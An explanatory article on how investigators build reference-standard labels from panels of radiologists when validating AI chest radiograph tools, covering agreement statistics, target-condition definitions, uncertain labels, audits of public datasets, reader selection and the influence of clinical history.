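# Establishing a reference standard from several readers when validating AI chest radiograph tools

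## Why chest radiograph tools are tested against radiologists' opinions

When investigators validate an AI tool that reads chest radiographs (chest X-rays), they score it against a reference standard, which is the set of labels they take as correct. AI papers often call it "ground truth". For most chest findings, the labels come from radiologists who looked at the same images, and radiologists often disagree about what a chest radiograph shows. If three radiologists read 1,000 images, they will give conflicting answers on some, and the investigators must combine those answers into one label per image before calculating the tool's accuracy. The choice of readers, the information they receive and the rule for combining their answers can all change the measured accuracy, even though the tool's output stays the same.

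### What the image shows and hides

The chest radiograph is one of the most common radiology examinations and typically the first for patients with chest pain, shortness of breath or cough, according to Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson (2019) in *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis*. X-rays pass through the chest to a detector. Dense tissue absorbs more of them and appears whiter, while air-filled lung appears dark. The edge of the heart is visible only because the lung next to it has a different density. If fluid or cells fill the air spaces there (radiologists call this consolidation), the edge disappears, and its absence may be the main clue that something is wrong.

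Different diseases can produce the same white patch on a chest radiograph. The Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Radiographic Manifestations of Tuberculosis* (2025), a primer for clinicians, explains that consolidated lung has the density of water whether it contains pus, blood, tumor cells or edema fluid (fluid leaked from blood vessels). A reader can therefore see an abnormality clearly and still be unable to tell from the image alone what it is.

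The image is also a flat projection of a three-dimensional body, so a good part of the lung lies behind or in front of other structures. Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*. They projected computed tomography (CT) scans of 55 healthy people into synthetic radiographs and had two radiologists outline the lungs in the customary way, along the borders of the heart, the diaphragm and the mediastinum (the central compartment between the lungs). On average, the outlines left out 27.3% of the lung volume (about 23% on the right and 33% on the left). A study from the 1990s had found 26.4%.

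Lung in these regions is still visible, since a well-exposed radiograph shows blood vessels through the heart, but a faint nodule there is easier to miss, for software as well as for people. In *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions*, the tool detected 264 nodules and missed 67. The missed nodules were more often in places where structures overlap, particularly around the large vessels at the root of the lung.

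### How a validation study scores a tool

A validation study runs the tool on a set of images and compares each output with the reference standard. The usual terms come from STARD, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines the target condition as the disease or condition that the test is expected to detect, and the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether that condition is present. It reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard without errors.

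The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives a worked example with 220 subjects in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The example is generic, but the test could be a chest radiograph tool and the condition could be pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
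|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Tool negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of subjects with the condition whom the tool flags, here 44/51 or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of subjects without the condition whom the tool does not flag, 168/169 or 99.4%. Prevalence is the share of all subjects who have the condition, 51/220 or 23.2%. Because only 51 subjects have the condition, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%. A larger study would narrow the interval, but it would still count subjects in the wrong column if the reference standard mislabeled them.

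Most AI tools give each image a score, and a table like the one above describes the tool at a single cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the tool flags more images, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off, and the table gives one point on it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen subject with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen subject without it, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a tool that scores at random and 1 for a tool that ranks every pair correctly.

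Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients, the setting and the definition of the reference standard.

### Why the standard usually comes from readers

In principle, investigators could often get better evidence about the patient. CT produces images in slices and so removes most of the overlap, pathologists can examine tissue, and investigators can wait to see what illness the patient turns out to have. But most patients who have a chest radiograph never get a CT or a biopsy. *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals* describes how UK doctors investigating possible lung cancer typically advise CT after an abnormal radiograph. Most patients with a normal radiograph therefore don't get a CT. Scanning everybody for a validation study would be expensive. Fewer than 1 in 200 primary care patients with a persistent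 cough eventually receive a diagnosis of lung cancer, so investigators would have to scan more than 200 of them for each cancer found.

Restricting the study to patients who already had a CT is cheaper, but most of these patients had a radiograph or symptoms that had already caused concern. The tool's accuracy in this group can differ a lot from its accuracy in everyone it is meant for, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

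Better evidence is available in some settings. Trauma patients often have a radiograph and a CT within hours of each other, and *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* used the CT reports of such patients as the standard for fractures, pneumothorax and other injuries. For lung cancer, the standard can come from follow-up. The review *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers* describes a cohort of 8,996 people with symptoms in which the standard was a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The ordinary clinical reading of the radiograph had a sensitivity of 75.4% and a specificity of 90.2%. A meta-analysis by Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 68%, though the confidence interval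 for specificity was very wide (49% to 87%). So roughly a fifth to a quarter of the patients with cancer had a radiograph that was not read as suspicious. If radiologists' readings had been the standard in those studies, most of these patients would presumably have counted as healthy.

A year of follow-up does not help with a condition like pulmonary edema, which can clear within days, or with the question of whether a sign is visible on a particular image. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of combining radiologists' opinions and concludes that reading the radiograph is often the only viable source of a reference standard.

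### Measuring how far readers agree

If the reference standard consists of opinions, their consistency matters. Raw agreement, the share of images on which two readers give the same answer, is the obvious measure of consistency, but it is badly misleading for rare findings.

Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 images as showing a nodule, and 5 of the images they mark are the same. They agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, so their raw agreement is 90%. But they agree on only a third of the 15 images that at least one of them marked. Two people who each picked 10 images at random would still agree on about 82 of the 100, because most images go unmarked.

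Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader says yes, the definition (set out in *Beyond kappa*, among many other places) is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. The readers' agreement is a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the finding were common, and each reader marked 50 images, 45 of which both marked, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

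Cohen's kappa is for two fixed readers. Panels are often larger, and different readers may see different images, which is why Duggan and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement between readers of the same image, and $D_e$ is the rate expected if answers were paired at random from the whole pool. In the nodule example, $D_o$ is 0.10. The pool has 20 positive and 180 negative answers, so two random answers differ with probability 0.181, and alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Both coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the data of Duggan and colleagues, even findings with an alpha of about 0.3 had raw agreement above 70%.

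These coefficients are also hard to compare because they change with prevalence. For example, two readers might each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% and make their errors independently. If half of the patients have the condition, they agree on 79% of images and kappa is 0.58. If 5% have it, the same readers agree on 89% of images, but kappa is 0.33. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* discusses this as the "prevalence paradox". Some statisticians reject the way kappa defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa treats readers as if they were always guessing, and so tends to understate agreement on rare diseases. Kappa is still more informative than raw agreement for a rare finding, but kappas from a hospital ward and a screening program are not comparable.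 The underlying counts (both readers positive, only one, neither) are worth having in any case.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A kappa of 0.44 also doesn't show why the readers differ. Duggan and colleagues sort disagreements on chest radiographs into detection, thresholding and classification.

In a detection disagreement, one reader finds something that another overlooks. The typical case is a subtle rib fracture. In one example image, individual readers missed a fracture of the right second rib but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out.

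In a thresholding disagreement, readers see the same thing but differ on whether it is enough to count as a finding. One radiologist may call slightly prominent lung markings normal, while another calls them mild pulmonary edema. Looking more closely does not necessarily settle this, because edema comes in degrees and someone has to decide where "mild" begins.

In a classification disagreement, readers agree that an abnormality is present but give it different names. One reader attributes a white patch to infection and another to edema. This happens largely because pus and edema fluid absorb X-rays to the same degree.

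Some findings, such as lung nodules, are prone to all of these problems. A reader can overlook a nodule, dismiss it as too faint to be real, or mistake it for another kind of opacity.

These disagreements all appear in a vote tally as one yes and one no, but they need to be handled differently. A second look can correct a missed fracture, a written definition can reduce disagreement about mild edema, and telling infection from edema may require information from outside the image. The weight of a lone positive vote also depends on the finding. If only one reader marks a rib fracture, that reader has quite likely seen something real, but a lone vote for mild edema may just reflect a lower threshold.

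### Why agreement does not show that readers are right

If the label has one true value, at least one reader is wrong whenever two readers disagree. In the nodule example, the two readers disagree on 10 images, and exactly one reader is wrong about each. That makes at least 10 errors in 200 readings, so their average accuracy cannot be above 95%. Agreement does not prove that the readers are right, because both could be wrong about any number of the other 90 images.

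The FDA guidance illustrates this by adding a second, imperfect test to its 220 subjects. If a panel of radiologists takes the place of that second test, the tool and the panel agree on 211 subjects but are both wrong on seven of them. They miss the condition in six people and flag it in one person who does not have it. Measured against the panel, the tool appears to have a sensitivity of 40/44, or 90.9%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%. An investigator with only the tool's output and the panel's labels could not detect the seven shared errors.

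Radiologists reading the same chest radiograph are likely to make some of the same errors, because they all see the same projection, with the same tissue hidden behind the heart. If a tumor leaves no visible trace, they will all agree that the image is clear, and adding more readers will not help. Radiologists also share training and habits, and a tool trained on their labels may miss some of the same findings they do.

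For this reason the FDA guidance advises against the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the comparator does not qualify as a reference standard. The results are calculated the same way but called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), three researchers at Google Health, applied the point to medical AI in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In their view a reference standard can be a widely accepted gold standard or, where none exists, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. They say developers who use anything weaker should report agreement with a comparative method, not accuracy. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* is stricter. It argues that because investigators usually cannot determine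 the target condition with certainty, a study that uses a reference standard instead can only measure how well the test agrees with that standard.

The dispute is over whether a panel of radiologists is a reference standard at all. Under the FDA's definition, it is one if it is the best available method for establishing the target condition. Under the guidance, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method is best. The case for a panel is strong when the target condition is an opacity visible on the radiograph, but much weaker when it is lung cancer.

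## Deciding what the labels must establish

A "positive" label on a chest radiograph can mean that the patient has a disease, that the image shows a sign, or that somebody should act on what it shows. A radiograph is often positive in one of these senses but not another. For example, a lung cancer may not show on the radiograph, and a visible healed scar may need no treatment. Investigators have to choose one of these meanings as the target condition before they recruit readers, because readers are the wrong source of labels for some target conditions.

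### Disease, visible sign or reason to act

Patients and doctors mostly care about disease, and the evidence for it can come from outside the radiograph. If a pathologist's examination of tissue decides the label, a tumor behind the heart that radiologists overlook does not cause an error in the reference standard. However, most patients never have the extra test, and disease that is invisible on a radiograph limits the sensitivity any tool can reach.

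A sign, such as consolidation or an enlarged heart shadow, is defined by its appearance, so readers are the natural judges of whether it is present. A sign is a fair target condition for a tool whose developers claim only that it finds what is visible. Labels based on signs do not identify patients whose disease is not visible on the radiograph.

The third option, a finding that should change care, is closest to how hospitals use a tool that picks out radiographs for follow-up, but it is the hardest to label from an image. A nodule that has not changed in ten years needs no action, but a reader without the earlier images cannot tell that it is unchanged. Visible abnormalities are also often harmless. In a cohort of outpatients without respiratory symptoms, 1.2% of radiographs showed a major abnormality, and 93% of those findings were false alarms.

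The tool's claim should decide between these options.

| The tool's claim | Target condition | Where the labels should come from |
|---|---|---|
| It detects lung cancer | Cancer in the patient | Pathology, with follow-up for people who have no biopsy |
| It detects active tuberculosis | Infection in the patient | Laboratory tests for the bacterium, usually in sputum |
| It marks consolidation | A sign on this image | Readers |
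| It selects people for further tests | A finding that should change care | Readers with CT, medical records and follow-up |

CT can show that a nodule exists, but confirming that it is malignant usually requires pathology, which is why a lung cancer study discussed in a later section used it. Confirming active tuberculosis requires a laboratory test because scars from an old infection can look like active disease. Laboratory results can also be wrong, for instance when a patient cannot cough up a good sample.

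Some findings can be labeled either as a condition of the patient or as a sign on the radiograph. A pneumothorax, for example, is a condition that CT shows well, and it can also appear as a visible line on the radiograph. A study of a tool that "detects pneumothorax" has to state whether failing to flag a small one that appears only on CT counts as a miss.

### One tool, three standards

A Korean study shows how much the choice matters. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT, on 5,887 consecutive people who had both a chest radiograph and a chest CT within a month at one of three health screening centers. The target condition was a "referable" abnormality, defined as any finding requiring further diagnosis or treatment.

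Three experienced chest radiologists set the first standard, mainly from the CT but also from later radiographs and medical records. They found referable abnormalities in 618 people (10.5%). Using the CT to review the radiographs retrospectively, they marked some very subtle lesions that a reader would struggle to find without it.

Three other radiologists then independently read the radiographs of those 618 people. At least one of them reported an abnormality in 405 people (6.9% of the cohort), and Kim and colleagues labeled these cases "visible". They labeled 227 cases (3.9%) "clear visible", which required "more than two" radiologists to report an abnormality. With three readers, that literally means all three, but Kim and colleagues may have meant two or more.

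The tool's output was the same throughout. It flagged about 1,821 people at its preset cut-off. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Standard | People with the target condition | Of these, flagged by the tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly CT | 618 | 431 | 69.7% | 73.6% | 0.77 |
| Visible on the radiograph | 405 | 335 | 82.7% | 72.9% | 0.84 |
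| Clearly visible | 227 | 204 | 89.9% | 71.4% | 0.87 |

(The abstract gives a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 78.8% for the strictest standard. Those figures would imply only about 1,390 flagged people, so they cannot describe the same cut-off.)

Sensitivity rises with each stricter standard because the harder cases move out of the positive group. Subtracting one row from the next gives the tool's results for each group. It flagged 90% of the people with clearly visible abnormalities, 74% of the 178 whose abnormalities were visible but not clearly so, and 45% of the 213 whose abnormalities none of the three readers identified. Specificity barely falls, because a few hundred extra people make little difference among more than 5,000 negatives.

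The values 0.77 and 0.87 are both valid, but they measure different things. The CT-based result measures how many of the people with something that needs attention are flagged by the tool, which is what a screening program would want to know. The tool flags about 70% of them, so a negative output is less reassuring than the other rows suggest. The reader-based results measure how often the tool flags what radiologists can see, which is more relevant to a hospital that wants the tool to catch oversights.

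The CT-based figure would be unfair only if it were compared with a radiologist's score against an easier standard. Under the same CT-based standard, the three readers between them flagged 405 of the 618 people (66%), slightly fewer than the tool. This doesn't show that the tool was better, because it also flagged 26% of the people without a referable abnormality. The readers saw only radiographs of people who were already positive on the first standard, so their false alarms weren't measured.

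Because of that restriction, the two reader-based standards also differ from what a panel would have produced without CT. A panel reading all 5,887 radiographs would presumably have reported abnormalities in some of the other 5,269 people. If the tool had flagged the same people, the panel's standard would have counted these shared errors as correct detections.

The study also has a mismatch between the claim and the target condition. The developer had trained the tool to find nodules or masses, consolidation and pneumothorax, but about two-thirds of the 618 people had other kinds of abnormality, such as widened airways (bronchiectasis) or scarring. Changing the standard from CT to clearly visible abnormalities helps little if the tool was not trained to find them. At the center where these other kinds were most common, the change raised the AUC only from 0.71 to 0.75, compared with a rise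 from 0.84 to 0.95 at another center.

Finally, "referable" is a much broader category than "cancer". Only 24 people in the cohort had a malignant tumor, so a study with cancer as its target condition would have had 24 positives instead of 618, and the tool's sensitivity could have been quite different.

### Writing the definition of a finding

A label that means "a sign on this image" still needs a detailed definition. Much of the thresholding disagreement described by Duggan and colleagues begins with a one-word label such as "edema" or "nodule". A usable definition specifies what the reader must see, its minimum severity or size, its location, and what to do if the reader cannot decide.

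Pulmonary edema can serve as an example. Suppose a tool is meant to alert doctors to patients who may need prompt treatment. Its developers might choose "at least moderate" edema and write the following definition:

- Mild: the vessels in the upper lungs are widened, but there is no sign of fluid in the lung tissue. This counts as negative.
- Moderate: fluid has thickened the tissue around the air spaces. The reader sees short horizontal lines at the edge of the lung, or thickened airway walls and blurred vessels. This counts as positive.
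- Severe: fluid has filled air spaces in both lungs and produced consolidation. This counts as positive.
- Uncertain: the image is too poor to grade, or another disease could explain the appearance.

Clinicians should decide the exact wording of the definitions, and another team could reasonably set the boundaries differently. But the readers need the definitions in writing before they start, preferably with example images from either side of the boundary between mild and moderate.

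The line affects the result even if every reader applies it perfectly. Take an invented set of 1,000 radiographs:

| Panel's label | Radiographs | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 35 |
| Mild | 140 | 56 |
| Moderate | 90 | 72 |
| Severe | 30 | 29 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 20 |

Excluding the uncertain images, 120 radiographs show at least moderate edema, and the tool flags 101 of them, a sensitivity of 84.2%. Its specificity is 89.2% (749/840). If the target condition were any edema, the 140 mild cases would count as positives, sensitivity would fall to 60.4% (157/260), and specificity would rise to 95.0% (665/700). A developer who chooses the definition after seeing these results can therefore largely choose the sensitivity and specificity to report.

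The 40 uncertain images also need a rule. Excluding them is common and simple, but it removes some of the hardest images, which the tool will still have to process in a hospital. Counting them as positive lowers the sensitivity to 121/160, or 75.6%. This can make sense if doctors would act on suspicion alone, since the target condition is then "edema that cannot be ruled out". Treating them as a separate class leaves the accuracy on the other 960 images unchanged and also shows that the tool flagged half of the uncertain ones.

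Keeping uncertain images in a separate class seems best for most purposes, because it lets anyone calculate the highest and lowest possible sensitivity. If the 20 flagged uncertain images truly showed at least moderate edema and the 20 unflagged ones did not, sensitivity would be 86.4%. In the opposite case, it would be 72.1%. If that range is too wide to support the claim made for the tool, the investigators need better evidence about the uncertain images, because a more convenient rule for labeling them would not settle what they show.

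Public datasets handle uncertain findings differently. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) note that CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, keeps "uncertain" as a label, while ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, often labels such findings yes or no. They find no consensus on how to handle uncertainty but favor keeping it in the labels because this better reflects clinical practice.

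### The unit of judgment

Investigators also have to decide what a single label applies to. For a tool meant to recognize normal radiographs, the natural unit is the whole image, since a single missed fracture makes a "normal" result wrong. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish test of such a tool on 1,529 patients from four hospitals. The tool sorted radiographs into "high-confidence normal" and everything else. Two thoracic radiologists provided the reference standard, a third resolved their disagreements, and none of them knew the tool's results.

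The category "normal" still needs a definition. A radiograph with a pacemaker and an old healed rib fracture is not strictly normal, but it may show nothing a doctor needs to know. In another study reported by RSNA, the two radiologists labeled images "remarkable" or "unremarkable" instead.

Whole-image labels overstate how well a tool finds particular abnormalities. If a patient has a nodule in the left lung and the tool flags a harmless shadow in the right, the image counts as a true positive. Labelling each finding separately fixes part of this problem, since a tool that reports pneumothorax gets no credit for an image that shows only a nodule. But these labels still don't show whether the tool responded to the right spot.

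Labels for each location show whether a tool found the right abnormality. Kim and colleagues had outlines of the abnormalities as well as a yes-or-no label for each person. The tool flagged about 70% of the people with referable abnormalities but correctly located only 48.1% of the lesions. It also made 0.384 false marks per radiograph, more than one for every three images. Some of the gap arises because a person can have several lesions, but some people counted as correct detections must have been flagged for the wrong place or for only one of their abnormalities.

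Even the 48.1% depends on a lenient rule that counted a mark as a hit if it overlapped the radiologists' outline by as little as one pixel. A tool that drew very large marks could do well on this measure. A study of a tool that directs the reader's eye needs a stricter rule, such as a minimum overlap or a maximum distance between centers.

### Judging a drafted report

Newer tools draft the whole radiology report. A draft contains many findings, their locations and severities, and a judgment of what matters, so it cannot be checked against a single yes-or-no label. Investigators have tried several alternatives.

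One way to evaluate a draft report is to ask doctors whether it is good enough. In Northwestern University's *Developing Custom AI Language Models to Interpret Chest X-Rays* (2023), five emergency physicians rated AI reports on 500 emergency department radiographs from one to five, where five meant they agreed with the report and would not change its wording. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Harrison.ai, cites an evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology with 117 cases and 2,840 ratings. Participants judged drafts by the company's earlier model clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The comparison is essential because even the radiologists' reports fell short in about a fifth of ratings.

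Whether a report counts as "acceptable" depends on where the threshold is set. ReachMD summarizes a comparison in which AI reports came close to radiologists' reports when minor revisions were allowed, but did worse when reports had to be acceptable as written. For referable abnormalities, the AI reports had higher sensitivity (81.2% against 59.4%) but lower specificity (81.0% against 93.6%), a trade-off that a rating of overall quality would not show.

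Another approach, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), uses an AI model to match the findings in a draft with those in a reference report and count the errors. On one set of chest radiograph reports, the method agreed with radiologists about as well as radiologists agreed with each other. When it was applied to models that write CT reports, most of them had a higher number of significant errors than a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. Several chest radiograph models did better than the template. Any test of drafted reports should include such a template, since most sentences in most reports describe something normal. Mistakes in the reference report also carry over into the method's error counts.

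The third approach is peer review, in which a second radiologist checks a finished report. The current example is First Read, a report-drafting tool from Aidoc. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive in July 2026 that First Read looks for over 100 diseases and writes a complete report for a radiologist to review. He also said validating a tool across so many diseases is difficult. According to Aidoc, First Read is investigational and the FDA has not cleared it. The FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a product priority review, covers four life-threatening findings.

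Aidoc released results from a preliminary study on November 30, 2026, in an announcement carried by Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest radiograph cases. Subspecialist radiologists rated each report without knowing whether it had involved First Read, using a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system that US radiologists use to score each other's readings. For chest radiographs, they agreed with 96.2% of the reports made with First Read and 93.9% of those made without it. Discrepancies likely to matter clinically occurred in 3.3% of the reports made with First Read and 4.8% of those made without it.

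The 31% reduction in the announcement is correct and amounts to 1.5 fewer discrepancies per 100 reports. Both rates are within the ordinary range. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing radiology reports, gives a discrepancy rate of about 3–5% for routine interpretations.

The study evaluates radiologists' final reports, not First Read's drafts, so if First Read invented a fracture and the radiologist deleted it, the error would not appear in the results. The study offers evidence on whether radiologists write better reports with the tool, but only if the cases and radiologists in the two groups are comparable. If radiologists used First Read more often on easy cases, the rates would differ even if the tool did nothing. The study also cannot give the tool's sensitivity for each disease. A finding present in one radiograph in a thousand would appear only about 20 times in 20,000 radiographs.

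Peer review of a smaller number of reports can easily miss a difference of this size. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a study in which reviewers checked 800 reports written with or without another drafting tool and found no difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41). If the reports were split evenly, discrepancy rates like those in Aidoc's study would have produced about 13 discrepancies in one group and 19 in the other, a gap that chance alone often produces.

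### Labels inherited from public datasets

Using a public dataset that already has labels means accepting its definition of the target condition. In the largest datasets, software extracted the labels from the original clinical reports. The target condition is then whatever the reporting radiologist chose to mention, as interpreted by the software. The labels often apply to the whole examination, so an image can have a label for a finding visible only on another view.

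Rafferty and Rajan tested such labels in CheXpert and in MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They took 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels, and asked two board-certified radiologists whether they agreed with the label. The radiologists agreed with 51.7% and 59.1% of the labels on MIMIC-CXR, and with 49.3% and 50.0% on CheXpert.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
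|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| "Lung cancer" | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

If the first radiologist is right, only 6 of the 20 MIMIC-CXR images labeled as pneumothorax show one. A perfect tool would flag those 6 and, when scored against the labels, appear to miss the other 14.

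Radiologists also disagree with each other, so some of this could be ordinary variation between readers. The two radiologists disagreed on about 20% of the images, mostly over subtle findings. But when Rafferty and Rajan checked the original reports for the disputed images, the reports supported the radiologists over the label in more than 80% of cases in MIMIC-CXR and in 64 of 70 in CheXpert. The labeling software was therefore the main source of the errors. In one example, it labeled an image as pneumonia although its report described no definite consolidation "to suggest pneumonia".

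The headline figures somewhat overstate the problem for the datasets as a whole. The audit gave each label equal weight, but "no finding", where agreement was high, is much more common in practice. Weighting the results by each label's frequency in the subsets the images came from raises agreement to about 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. The figures for individual findings are also rough because there were only 20 images per label.

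The "lung cancer" row has a separate problem because neither dataset has that label. Rafferty and Rajan followed a radiologist's advice and took "lung lesion" to mean lung cancer. A benign nodule is a lesion but not a cancer, so a radiologist could reject the new label on an image where the original one was correct. Some of the very low agreement may come from this change of target condition rather than from the software.

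For a validation study, these labels are useful for finding candidate images, for example to collect enough cases of pneumothorax. The investigators then need fresh labels that follow their own definition. Fresh labels from image readers may still differ from a correctly extracted report, because the reporting radiologist often knew more about the patient. The next section describes a Cambridge comparison that examines this difference.

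## Choosing the readers and what they are allowed to see

Investigators who collect fresh labels have to recruit a panel of readers and decide what to show them. Both choices affect the labels, because some readers mark far more images as positive than others, and the same reader may mark an image differently after learning that the patient has a fever.

### Who should sit on the panel

The panel should be good at recognizing the target condition in the kind of patients the tool will be used for, and routine readers sometimes aren't. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* compared local radiologists, an expert panel and a tool on 3,705 chest radiographs from township health centers in China. The experts saw active tuberculosis on 76 radiographs. The local radiologists marked 25 of these (33%), and the tool flagged 92%. The local radiologists also marked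 26 radiographs that the experts judged negative.

The published agreement figures imply that if the local radiologists had been the standard, the tool's sensitivity would have been 82% instead of 92%, because it flagged about 42 of the 51 radiographs those radiologists marked. About half of the radiographs counted as positive would have been ones on which the experts saw no active tuberculosis. The experts' labels are opinions too, so none of these figures shows how many people were infected.

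Seniority is not a reliable guide when choosing readers. *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* compared four groups of readers, two from Nepal and two from Cameroon, against bacteriological results. A senior Nepali radiologist had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 48%, so he or she marked about half of the people without tuberculosis as positive. This may be sensible in a clinic where missing an infectious patient is the worst error, but it would give a reference standard many false positives. At matched sensitivity, one of the AI tools, CAD4TB, was significantly more specific than the senior radiologist, a Cameroonian field radiologist and a teleradiology company. It was not significantly more specific than a group of residents and junior radiologists.

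Very experienced specialists also disagree. Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, used three pediatric radiologists and a pediatric tuberculosis specialist, each with over 15 years of experience. Their intraclass correlation coefficient for signs of tuberculosis was only 0.29 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa.

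Some readers give different answers when they read the same radiograph twice. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists read the same 1,278 radiographs twice, once as digital files and once as smartphone photos of the printed film. The kappa between the two readings was 0.85 for one radiologist and 0.53 for the other.

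None of these studies separates the effect of subspecialty from that of experience or country of practice, so the evidence for any particular qualification is weak. Thoracic radiologists are still a reasonable choice for subtle nodules, and pediatric radiologists for children. It is also reasonable to include readers who work where the tool will be used, since they know which diseases are common there. Investigators can probably learn more about candidates from a short pilot than from their résumés. They can give each candidate some images whose answers are known from CT or laboratory tests, with a few duplicates mixed in, and check the candidate's errors, threshold for reporting a finding, and consistency. Anyone who labeled the tool's training images is a poor choice, because the tool may have learned that person's habits.

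### Clinical history

Investigators have studied clinical history more than any other part of reader context. The best-known experiment, by Doubilet and Herman in 1981, used only seven chest radiographs, which contained eight abnormalities. Readers saw the radiographs with either an unrelated history or one that suggested the abnormality. According to the systematic review by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, readers detected 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated history and 84% with the suggestive one. The history had suggested all nine false positives.

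A clinical history could direct the reader's eye to something real, or it could make the reader more willing to call a doubtful shadow abnormal. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) found support for the first effect in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*. Correct prompts improved detection, while plausible but wrong prompts led to very few false positives.

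In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) told radiologists that some children with normal radiographs had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The radiologists reported more features of bronchiolitis on these images and were more confident about them. Babcook and colleagues attached false histories only to equivocal radiographs, where suggestion has more influence, and this may explain why their result differed from Berbaum's.

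The benefit also varies with the finding. Castillo and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment with 247 chest radiographs in which history did not significantly affect how well five readers detected nodules, pneumothorax or interstitial disease (disease of the tissue around the air spaces). In another experiment, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions but not simple nodules.

Many of these experiments had a weakness in how they measured accuracy. Test, Shah and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* that earlier investigators often counted a reading as correct if it matched the final interpretation in the medical record. The radiologist who wrote that interpretation usually knew the history, and readers given the same history will tend to move toward the same answer whether or not it is right.

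Test and colleagues measured whether clinical history changed agreement between readers. Six radiologists read 100 children's radiographs for signs of pneumonia without clinical histories, then again six months later with them. Agreement barely changed for most findings and improved only for air bronchograms (air-filled airways that show up against white lung), where kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53. But each radiologist changed their answer about infiltrate in the air spaces on an average of 10 radiographs. Three became more likely to report it and two less likely. For one boy with a cough and abnormal breath sounds, four radiologists switched from no to yes and one from yes to no.

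Some of those changes would have happened anyway after six months. Still, clinical history evidently does not shift all readers' interpretations in the same direction, and it may even reduce their agreement. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, kappa among three readers fell from 0.41 to 0.32 when they received clinical information. The least experienced reader's sensitivity for metastases rose from 31% to 63%, while the most experienced reader's stayed at 56%. These numbers are very rough because each reader had only 16 positive cases.

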